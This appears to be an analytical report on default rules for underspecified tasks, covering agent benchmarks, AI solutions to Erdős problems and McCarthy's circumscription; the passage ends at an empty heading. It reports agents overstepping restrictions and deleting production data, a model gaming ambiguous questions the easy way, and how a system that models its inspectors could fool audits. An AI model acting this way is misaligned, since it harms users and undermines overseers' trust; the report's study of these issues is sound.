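# Conservative default rules for underspecified tasks, without a model of the author

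## Underspecified tasks, literal solvers and default rules

A task is underspecified when its written form allows results that the person who set it would reject. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives the example of an AI assistant that is asked to clean up a computer desktop and deletes every file on it. The assistant has done what the request literally asked, since the desktop is now clean. The owner of the files never thought to rule out deletion because the point seemed too obvious to mention.

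People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even where an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). Other gaps are harmless. Someone who asks for a chart without naming a colour may have no preference about the colour. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, separates these harmless gaps from gaps where the speaker does have a preference, perhaps an implicit one, about what was left open. A task is underspecified only if it has a gap of the second kind.

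Designers have two broad ways to deal with this. They can build the machine to work out what the author (the person or group who set the task) probably wanted, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally": someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. Or designers can fix a default rule beforehand for filling the gaps, such as "change as little as possible", and have the machine apply it whoever the author is. A default rule needs no author model, meaning that nothing in the running system represents or infers what the author wants.

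### Satisfying solutions and intended solutions

The specification, *S*, is the task as its author wrote it down. It may be written as logic, code, tests, a reward function (a formula that scores a machine's behaviour) or plain words. A satisfying solution is any output that meets *S* as written, and Sat(*S*) is the set of all satisfying solutions. The intended solutions, *I*, are the members of Sat(*S*) that the author would also accept. The task is underspecified when *I* is strictly smaller than Sat(*S*). Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They call a problem ambiguous when the solutions that meet its stated requirements include all the acceptable ones and some unacceptable ones.

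Given *S*, a literal solver searches Sat(*S*) and returns whatever it finds. Its output, a literal solution, may or may not lie in *I*. A literal solution is vacuous if it succeeds because the specification requires little or nothing. For example, if a programmer asks a machine to make every test pass and the project contains no tests, doing nothing is a vacuous solution. The same problem occurs in mathematics, where a machine can prove a formal statement that is much easier than the theorem its author had in mind.

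Kobalczyk and colleagues also split the author's preferences over outputs into two factors:

p\*(h | *S*) = 1[h meets R] × p̃\*(h | R, C)

Here h is a candidate output, R the stated requirements and C the surrounding context. The first factor is 1 if h meets the requirements and 0 if it does not, whoever is asking. The second varies from author to author, even when the requirements and the context stay the same. A default rule keeps the first factor and puts something author-free in place of the second. As a function, it looks like this:

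d(*S*, *w*) ∈ Sat(*S*) ∪ {no solution}

where *w* is the state of the world when the solver starts. The specification and the world are its only inputs.

If Sat(*S*) is finite and a solver picks from it uniformly at random instead of following a default rule, the chance of an intended solution is |*I*| / |Sat(*S*)|, which for most real tasks must be tiny. There are far more ways to clear a desktop, for example, than its owner would accept. A default rule assumes that the intended solutions, or at least the harmless ones, lie mostly in a region of Sat(*S*) that a designer can describe without knowing who will be asking.

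### How far literal solvers go wrong

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 48 tasks that they carry out with software tools. Each task has a complete version and versions that blur or omit some of the information. The study ran five language models in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. When the instructions omitted the restrictions on what the agent was allowed to do, agents finished the work about as often as with complete instructions (77.5% of runs against 77.0%). Compliance with those restrictions fell from 98.7% to 4.7%, and no run both finished the work and complied.

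That zero probably overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers stocked the environments with tools that led outside the restrictions. It is more telling that completion hardly changed, because someone who checked only whether the agents had finished would have noticed nothing. Omitting the goal caused a more obvious failure, with completion dropping to 13.8%.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in agents that maintain live software systems. The study used 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of job, varying how clearly each one stated the action, the target and the extent of the consequences. The agents worked without a human approving each step, which is how many people now run them. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted at all, depending on the agent and model, it touched the wrong object or went further than the job required.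 Ji and colleagues conclude that underspecification mostly makes agents guess rather than fail. They cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent with a job in a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol warned that the model could treat any action as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it, which is close to the definition of a literal solver.

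### Four candidate rules

Four default rules have serious support:

- Minimal change: pick the satisfying solution closest to what already exists.
- Fewest side effects: pick the satisfying solution with the fewest effects on the surroundings that the task did not require.
- Weakest solution: pick the satisfying solution that commits to least, so that every stronger one is a special case of it.
- Refusal: return no solution when the task has more than one reading.

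The rule about change differs from the rule about side effects, because a small change can have large side effects. A one-character edit to a mailing program, for example, can send a message to every customer a company has. A rule about side effects also requires the designer to choose a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare the result against, and a deviation measure, which is a formula for how far the result is from that baseline. Some writers still combine the two rules. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an encyclopedia-style page on advanced AI that carries out limited orders, describes "low impact" as causing minimum side effects and changing as little as possible of the rest of the universe.

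Asking a clarifying question differs from refusing because it gets new information from the author. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, nevertheless counts such a question as a form of abstention.

### Why leave the author out?

The best-known argument for doing without a model of the author comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability or better. It distinguishes what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval or a quick look. A human model, in the paper's sense, captures those procedures. One example is a program that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described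 outcome.

Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments. If the AGI contains no model of human judgement, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, since the AGI had no way to aim for what looks good to people. If it does contain such a model, it may instead have found something that inspectors like. The inspectors cannot easily tell which has happened, because the AGI has modelled the judgement they use to inspect its designs. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audit and compare it to a student studying past tests instead of the material. They admit that leaving out the human model does not solve the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rejecting odd-looking designs and rebuilding the system also slowly select for designs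 that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that selection pressure to be weaker.

They also cite the risk of bugs. A sign error in an objective about solving puzzles makes the machine bad at puzzles, but the same error in an objective built on human preferences could be horrifying. A small design change could also turn a system that predicts people well into one that manipulates them, and a system that accurately represents someone's values gives blackmailers something to threaten. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and that a system that models goal-directed people might produce goal-directed subsystems of its own, though they think the added risk of such subsystems is small.

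Garrabrant later emphasized a different argument in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, transcribed in Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He argued that overseers might one day learn to tell whether a machine is thinking about physics or about people, but had little hope of telling honest thought about people from manipulative thought. With a ban on all thought about people, they could at least check whether the machine complied. Shah was more hopeful about oversight, which seems to require machines that know something about humans.

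What did Kumar and Garrabrant expect such systems to do? They mention theorem proving, atomically precise manufacturing, puzzle solving, tools with clear formal specifications, and oracles, which only answer questions. Program synthesis, where a machine writes code to meet a formal specification, would fit the list. They also concede a good deal:

- It is unclear how to get from a superb theorem prover to a better future, or how to specify useful work in complex domains without modelling people.
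- Even abstract tasks leak information about whoever set them. A transit system is for human passengers, and puzzles carry traces of their designers.
- Explicit specifications are fragile, because they usually omit things people care about, and no one knows how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without a human model.
- Imitating human thinking may simply be the best way to perform well.

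Default rules matter because specifications are fragile. Kumar and Garrabrant write that avoiding human models requires either people, or machines that do not model people, to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. A default rule would be an easy way for a machine to do this without modeling people. Kumar and Garrabrant count measures of side effects among the existing work that needs no human model, but note that these measures make most sense for agents acting in the real world, which probably need to model humans anyway.

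Another argument for the rules is that they may be easier to get right. In the discussion under Arbital's page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, defends machines that try to avoid unnecessary effects and report the large ones they expect, so that a person can check. Such a machine could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-run influence of AI burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky thinks this is "plausibly a LOT easier" than predicting humans in full, but he grants that a naive version would go badly wrong. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that "do no harm" can be formulated directly without predicting what the user would call a harm.

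There are also simpler reasons for using default rules, which apply to any fixed rule. Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgement to rules, grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI says it writes defaults into its specification partly for predictability, although a model could in theory derive many of them from broader principles. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the risks of agents' actions as an insurance problem, pairs each risky action with a safe substitute, so that "send email" becomes "save draft". The contract fixes the pairing in advance so that an operator cannot pick a convenient substitute afterwards.

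Only these plainer reasons seem to apply to present-day systems. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves note that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a generated virtual world. A language model has already learned a great deal about people, and telling it to change as little as possible removes none of that knowledge, so the independent audit would require a solver built differently.

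### What "no author model" could mean

The phrase can cover three different things, and a rule may avoid one of them while relying heavily on another.

The narrowest kind is a model of this particular author, built from past requests, stated preferences or observed behaviour. None of the four rules needs one, but many similar-sounding rules do. For example, the model specification printed in *SIGMA* (2026) tells an AI model to avoid side effects that its "principal hierarchy", the parties it answers to, would not sanction. To follow that rule, the AI model has to predict what those parties would sanction.

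A model of people in general is harder to remove. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that preference training, which adjusts a language model towards outputs that people rate highly, fits it to the average of a population and can fail users whose wishes differ. Their own method chooses clarifying questions, and to try to keep it neutral they treat every solution that satisfies the task as equally likely to be the one wanted. But they draw the candidate solutions from a language model, so the sampling reintroduces assumptions about what people usually want. The same will happen with any default rule that relies on a language model to decide what counts as a change or an effect. A system that uses those assumptions to fill a gap in the task is inferring what the author wants, and so has a model of the author.

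Default rules also depend on human judgement at design time. Somebody picks the rule, the baseline and the deviation measure, presumably because the results seem reasonable. Under OpenAI's specification, for example, the model should do nothing when two of its highest-level principles conflict. A machine can apply that default without representing anyone's wishes, but people at OpenAI decided that mistaken inaction was better than mistaken action. Every rule depends on its designers in this way, and some critics hold that every default therefore contains a hidden model of human intent. But Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about audits and manipulation concern what the running system knows, so they do not obviously apply to judgement that stays with the designers.

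### What would count as success

A good default rule has to exclude harmful literal solutions while keeping useful ones. Either is easy alone, since a system that refuses every task never deletes a file, and a literal solver almost always returns something. Huang and colleagues therefore score completion and compliance separately and count a run as successful only if it achieves both. Ji and colleagues specified by hand, for each job, which objects the agent should change and which it must leave alone. Askell and colleagues insist that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and treat the risk of excessive caution as just as real as the risk of harm.

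Even a very good default rule cannot always give the right result, because its output d(*S*, *w*) depends only on the specification *S* and the state of the world *w*. AgentAbstain gives the example "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. Two people with identical mailboxes could both type this request, one wanting only the old messages archived and the other wanting only to be rid of the newsletters. The rule does the same thing for both, so at least one of them gets the wrong result, however much the rule is refined.

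The rule can still affect how bad the wrong result is. Archiving will annoy the person who wanted to unsubscribe, but they can undo it. With permanent deletion, either of them could lose something they can never recover. Avoiding the worst solutions that satisfy the task is therefore a more realistic aim for a default rule than always finding the intended one, provided the rule still gives enough authors something they can use.

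## Literal solutions in machine-solved mathematics

In mathematics, experts can judge whether a proof solves a problem as written separately from whether it answers the question the problem's author intended, so they can count how often literal solutions miss that question. The best count so far comes from the open problems of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 41% of them solved.

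### Seven hundred problems, thirteen answers

In December 2025 Google DeepMind spent a week running a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in verifier filters out arguments that look wrong. It returned 212 candidate solutions, which human mathematicians graded. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The graders set aside 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

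So about one in five satisfying solutions was intended, and scoring Aletheia on correctness alone would have counted almost five times as many successes as it had.

Feng and colleagues describe the other 50 as valid but mathematically meaningless. Many were vacuous because the agent had read the problem in a way that made it trivial. Some of the trouble came from copying errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's papers, but most came from technical terms with more than one accepted definition. "Convolution", for instance, can combine two functions over pairs of numbers that add up to n or pairs that multiply to n. Bloom's site specifies its conventions, but the researchers had not given them to Aletheia.

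*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), DeepMind's paper introducing the agent, reports more generally that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends "to misinterpret the question in a way that is easiest to answer" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). The researchers compare this to specification gaming, where a machine scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

Selection would produce much the same pattern even in a solver with no such habit. The 50 unintended solutions come from only 7% of the 700 problems, but the intended versions were mostly too hard for the agent, so the few problems with an accidental easy reading made up most of what it could solve. A verifier that checks the argument against the text will pass these solutions because the argument is correct.

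This also means that the one-in-five figure describes one agent at one time. A stronger solver should solve more problems as intended, so accidental solutions should make up a smaller share of its successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of the most interesting problems still open, notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved by then were obscure and could be solved with small modifications of known techniques. It names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture.

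### Erdős-75: a slip by the author

One of Aletheia's solutions went wrong even though the website had copied the problem accurately and the problem was not trivial. Erdős-75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours its points need so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An independent set is a set of points with no lines among them. The listed problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which, for every ε > 0, every finite piece with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

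Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem supplies a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Points of the same colour form an independent set, so the most common colour gives an independent set of at least

n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3)

points. For large n this is more than n^(1−ε), which completes the proof.

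After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues discovered that the question should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Erdős omitted this condition from the 1995 paper that the website copied, but he stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in another 1995 paper.

The omission matters because it lets a solver use a much bigger graph. Another DeepMind model worked on a harder version of the listed problem, in which the independent set must contain a fixed fraction of the n points. This version omits the same condition. After people repaired one step, the model's proof gives a set containing a quarter of the points. But its graph has 2^ℵ₁ points, more than ℵ₁, so this stronger result still does not answer the question Erdős intended.

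### Erdős-728: a question nobody could pin down

Erdős-728 concerns how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The wording on the website required a and b to exceed εn, for a small constant ε, and the gap to exceed C log n. It set no upper limit on the gap, which made the problem trivial. If a = b = n, both products equal n!·n!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is n, which grows faster than any multiple of log n.

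Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, on 4 January 2026. The proof was based on an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. People on the website's forum agreed on what the problem should be and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the agreed version. It could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

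The new result covers gaps between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂. It also keeps a and b at or below (1 − ε)n, which rules out the easy example above. Sothanaphan writes that this was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The mathematics may have been autonomous, but people on the forum, not the machines, worked out which problem to solve.

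Nobody could check the forum's reading with Erdős, so Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page with a formal version of the question, says only that the result appears to answer the question in the intended spirit. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists the result as an answer to a strengthened formulation, because the original statement was ambiguous.

### Formal statements and their errors

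Writing problems in a formal language does not fully solve this, because a formal statement has one exact meaning, which may still be the wrong one. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof. But as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, an accepted proof shows that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms. Somebody still has to review whether that statement captures the intended problem.

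*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository, run from Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its contributors call a formal statement that fails to capture the intended mathematics a misformalization, and they sort these errors into three levels. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit but the person formalizing it makes a mistake. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but leaves out detail. At the source level, the text itself does not say what its author intended. The contributors have repaired 291 such errors:

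| Level | Type of error | Repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket in Erdős-1054 put "equals infinity" inside a limit instead of after it |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | A definition of "all coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The formal version dropped a condition that the text contained |
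| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | The text meant "for all sufficiently large N" but did not write it |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | One version of Erdős-918 lost the words "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | Erdős-728 lacked its upper limit |

In the semantic example, a small slip makes the statement vacuous. Zero is even, and every polynomial has zero coefficients above its degree, so under that definition no polynomial has only odd coefficients. Any claim about "every polynomial whose coefficients are all odd" is then trivially true.

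Translation errors make up 87% of the repairs and implicit conventions only 8%, whereas conventions caused most of Aletheia's trouble. One reason for the difference is that Aletheia worked from the informal text, so there was no Lean translation to get wrong. The repository's figures also count only errors that somebody noticed, and a misplaced bracket is probably easier to notice than an assumption that specialists never write down.

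### Erdős-978: repairing a statement

Erdős-978 needed several attempts. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k, with whole-number coefficients, that does not factor into simpler polynomials. The original question was whether, for infinitely many n, f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it.

An early version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, the repository's page on the question, allowed any degree k above 2. Taken literally, that version has a trivial answer. When k is 3, k − 2 is 1, and the only 1-power-free numbers are 1 and −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often, so the answer is no.

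Some polynomials also have a fixed divisor, a number that divides every value they take. For example, the product n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) is always a multiple of 16. Adding a suitable odd multiple of 16 gives a polynomial of degree 6 that does not factor but whose values are all still multiples of 16. Since 16 = 2⁴, none of these values is 4-power-free, and the answer is again trivially no.

Google DeepMind later restricted the question to polynomials with a positive leading coefficient and a degree above 3 that is not a power of two. It still ruled out any polynomial whose values are all divisible by the (k − 1)th power of some prime. The degree-6 example meets all these conditions, because 2⁵ does not divide all its values. The wording in *Formal Conjectures* excludes it by ruling out any polynomial whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of some prime. A number theorist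 reading the original question would probably have silently ignored all these cases as obviously not what Erdős meant.

### Using literal solvers to find bad statements

The repository's maintainers use literal solving to find errors in their formal statements. They regularly run AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on the collection to attempt both proofs and disproofs. On inspection, most of the results expose misformalizations. For Erdős-918, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft that required certain parts of a graph to have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀, whereas an older paper by Erdős and Hajnal had required at most ℵ₀. The maintainers correct such statements and report what they learn to Bloom's website, which has led to clearer wording there.

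They also write small test statements with known answers, which can reveal a faulty definition before anyone relies on it, and a person inspects any claimed solution to an open conjecture. Even so, an audit of 100 statements from the solved part of the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of those three offered a trivial shortcut.

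A rate of two in 100 is mostly harmless in a benchmark of solved problems. It could matter much more on open problems, where a few problems with trivial shortcuts can account for most of the correct answers, as 7% of the Erdős list did for Aletheia. In early runs with modest budgets, AlphaProof and two other systems solved none of a sample of 100 open conjectures. If a couple of those conjectures had contained trivial shortcuts, they might have been the only "successes".

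Agreeing on the statement beforehand does help. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can break down in finite time. The formal version of the proof used the repository's existing statement with only technical adaptations, so readers could see exactly what OpenAI had proved and that it covered two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

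### How the four default rules fare

Minimal change and fewest side effects are of little help in choosing between a vacuous proof and an intended one. A proof deletes no files and alters no programs, so the two rank equally under both rules. A designer could instead apply minimal change to the problem statement, and tell the solver to stay as close as possible to the printed words, but with Erdős-75 that leads to the flawed version. Reviewers' time might count as a side effect, but good proofs also take time to check, so a rule that minimized it would mostly favour submitting nothing.

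Preferring the weakest solution tends to make things worse, because in all three of these problems it favours the vacuous or unintended answer. In Erdős-728, a proof that gaps between C₁ log n and C₂ log n occur also proves that gaps above C₁ log n occur, so the trivial version is weaker. In Erdős-75, any graph that meets the intended conditions also meets the listed ones, so the literal solution is again weaker. In Erdős-978, the missing conditions made the literal claim stronger but its disproof weaker, since any polynomial that fails will do, not only a well-behaved one. Similarly, a controller can meet its specification by breaking the assumptions it depends on.

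A solver could instead aim for the strongest version it can prove. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a repository version of Erdős-124 that contained an unintended extra assumption, and the proof still held without the assumption because it never used it. This approach can protect against a misstated problem, but it is the opposite of the weakest-solution rule, and the strengthened Erdős-75 shows that it can still miss the condition that matters.

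Refusal is more promising, as it is for agents acting on vague instructions, but only if the solver notices the ambiguity. A solver could reasonably notice that "convolution" has two meanings. It would have had much more trouble with Erdős-75, where the printed text was clear but wrong. Even the human experts on the project needed outside help to spot the error.

A suspiciously easy proof is an unreliable sign of misreading, because some of the intended questions were easy. Feng and colleagues found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős-1089, apparently without its authors realizing. Treating easy proofs as suspect also requires a minimal model of the author. Erdős often offered prizes, and according to *FrontierMath Erdős* the amounts reflected how difficult or important he thought the problems were. A three-line solution to a problem with a large prize should therefore arouse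 suspicion, but only through an inference about what Erdős would have bothered to ask.

The researchers could have included the site's conventions, which Bloom had already written down, in the prompt. This would have been much simpler than any of the four rules and would probably have done more. Aletheia would not have needed to infer anything about Erdős or anyone else, because a person had already done the interpreting. It might not have produced many more intended solutions, since the intended problems were mostly hard, but it would have spared the reviewers many of the 50 meaningless ones. It would not have fixed Erdős-75 or the vague wording of Erdős-728.

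The harm in all these cases was wasted expert time. Feng and colleagues had used an AI verifier because they could not review 700 answers by hand, but the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether the surviving solutions were new and addressed the intended problem. Checking the proofs was easier. When a proof turned out to be meaningless, the team could discard it and correct the statement behind it, losing only the hours spent. If an agent empties a database because it followed an instruction literally, the user can lose data as well as time.

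## The case for changing as little as possible

A working program usually meets requirements that nobody wrote down. Another program may depend on the order of its output, or a colleague may rely on the wording of an error message. An author who asks for one small fix will not list these requirements and probably could not. The main argument for minimal change is that whatever an agent leaves alone keeps meeting them, even if the agent has not identified them. The rule needs no model of the author because the existing program already contains much of what the author wants.

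Writing everything down instead is hopeless, as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explained in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of a rowboat. Crossing a river in one requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of more conditions. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

### Missionaries, cannibals and a bridge

McCarthy's main example is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that seats two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. How can everyone get across?

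McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the person who set the puzzle excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The solver objects to the standard answer because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

All of these solutions and objections are consistent with the words of the puzzle. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people don't need to be told. He wanted a general rule that would lead a machine to read the puzzle the same way.

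His rule, circumscription, is to assume that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the stated facts. Suppose A(P) is a statement about a property P. Circumscription adds the following for any other property Φ:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

If the statement would still be true with a property Φ in place of P, and everything that has Φ also has P, then everything that has P also has Φ.

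The same idea can be put in terms of models. A model of a statement is a way the world could be that makes the statement true. One model is smaller than another with respect to P if the two differ only in which things have P, and everything that has P in the first also has it in the second. A minimal model is one with no smaller model. Everything that circumscription allows a solver to conclude is true in all the minimal models.

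For example, take a world that contains only two objects, A and B, and the statement "A is a block or B is a block". The statement has three models: only A is a block, only B is, or both are. The first two are minimal, but the third is not, because either object could stop being a block and the statement would still be true. A solver can therefore conclude that there is exactly one block, but not which object it is. If someone adds that both are blocks, the solver has to withdraw that conclusion. McCarthy called this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new facts can undo a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

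Applied to the river, circumscription removes the bridge and the helicopter because nothing in the puzzle forces them to exist, but it also removes the oars for the same reason. McCarthy therefore writes the background knowledge as a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The solver then minimizes the things that could prevent it, so the leak and the sea monster disappear and the boat is usable. This requires a language that treats "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that can exist. In an earlier draft, *Circumscription* (1979), McCarthy recalls that he at first found this solution too ad hoc, and notes that the minimal models depend on the basic terms chosen to describe the facts.

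Some people had suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge is unlikely. McCarthy replied that it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given a situation with these cannibals. People also settle on the normal reading before they even think of sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely sea monsters are.

McCarthy thought the rule was safer in puzzles than in real situations. In a puzzle, everyone accepts that nothing matters except what the puzzle and common sense supply. If six real people came to a river and asked for help, McCarthy would treat the absence of a bridge as only a hypothesis, and a cautious program could look for more facts before acting on it. Most tasks given to agents are more like the real situation. A solver that applied the rule without looking would never mention a bridge, even though the travellers would presumably want to know about it.

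### The frame problem

Circumscription can also limit what a solver assumes will change. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying in a logical system everything that an action leaves unchanged. Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast. Anyone would say he is still awake, but a logical system cannot prove it without an axiom that eating breakfast does not put people to sleep. A world with 100 facts and 50 kinds of action could need up to 5,000 of these axioms.

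It is possible to write them all out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* reports that this works even for quite complex problems. McCarthy proposed a shorter way, which is to assume that facts stay true unless something abnormal happens:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))

Here T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and RESULT(e, s) is the situation after event e. AB(f, e, s) means that event e is abnormal with respect to f, so f may stop being true. The solver then applies minimal change as a rule of logic by circumscribing AB, which means assuming no more abnormalities than the other facts require.

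The assumption is safer in some circumstances than in others. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who goes to a shop with $20 in a wallet can assume that the money will still be there later, but not someone who leaves the $20 on the counter.

### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked whether minimizing abnormality gives the answers people expect. They were at Yale, and their example became known as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

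1. A person is alive at the start.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun is abnormal with respect to staying alive, and the person is then dead.
4. Facts persist through events that are not abnormal with respect to them.

Someone loads the gun, waits a while and shoots. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, because Hanks and McDermott meant it to have none. They expected the rule to conclude that the person dies, but it allows two histories:

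| Moment | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| Only abnormality | Shooting ends the person's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

We get the intended history by working forwards in time. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to being alive, so the person is still alive after the gun is loaded. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, since nothing requires waiting to unload it. Axiom 3 then requires one abnormality, when the shot kills the person.

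The solver reaches the unintended history by working backwards from the shot, which it assumes is not abnormal. By axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. But by axiom 2 it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This history also has one abnormality.

A history with no abnormalities is impossible, because the person would still be alive and the gun still loaded at the moment of the shot, which axiom 3 makes abnormal. Each history above therefore has the fewest abnormalities possible, and since neither one's abnormalities include the other's, both are minimal. The solver can conclude only what the two have in common, which leaves open whether the person lives or dies. A solver that picked one could conclude that firing the gun was safe.

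Hanks and McDermott got the same two answers in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in a logic McDermott had helped invent, so the trouble was not limited to circumscription. They also got both answers when they represented time differently.

### Repairing the rule

As an early repair, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Under this rule, the gun stays loaded through the wait and the person dies. Vladimir Lifschitz reached a similar result with a version of circumscription that minimizes abnormalities one at a time, in an order the designer specifies, such as earliest first.

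Putting changes off is not always right, though. Hanks and McDermott point out that if several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded.

Other researchers added knowledge about causes. Leora Morgenstern and Lynn Stein minimized changes that nothing in the story motivates. Hector Geffner treated uncaused events as abnormal, and Hudson Turner later developed this into a logic in which everything that is true must have a cause. A fact that persists can count as caused if it was caused before. Nothing causes the gun to unload, so these approaches reject that outcome.

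Counting changes is not always enough to pick the right outcome without knowledge of causes. Suppose that whenever a car's ignition is on and its battery is not dead, the engine runs. It follows logically that if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead, which is how a mechanic would explain why a car failed to start. Now someone turns the key in a car with a good battery. Either the engine starts and the battery stays good, or the engine stays off and the battery goes dead. Each outcome has one change besides the ignition, so counting changes cannot decide between them. We rule out the second because we know that an engine's failure to start does not drain the battery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Turner's logic does not fully settle how to prevent the rule from being read backwards in this way.

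Hanks and McDermott thought repairs of this kind gave up the original idea. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition to logic that worked the same way for every problem. If a designer has to work out which changes are acceptable and then write a special axiom to produce them, the axiom does not justify anything. They called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations".

For a default rule, the concession is serious but limited. The repaired rule can still do without a model of the author, because knowing that waiting does not unload a gun only requires knowledge about guns. But "change as little as possible" no longer picks an answer by itself. The designer also has to supply an account of what causes what, and the rule will only be as good as that account. A present-day language model has enough information about guns to avoid this mistake, but it can still have to choose between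 equally small changes, which is common when repairing a program.

### Finding the smallest patch

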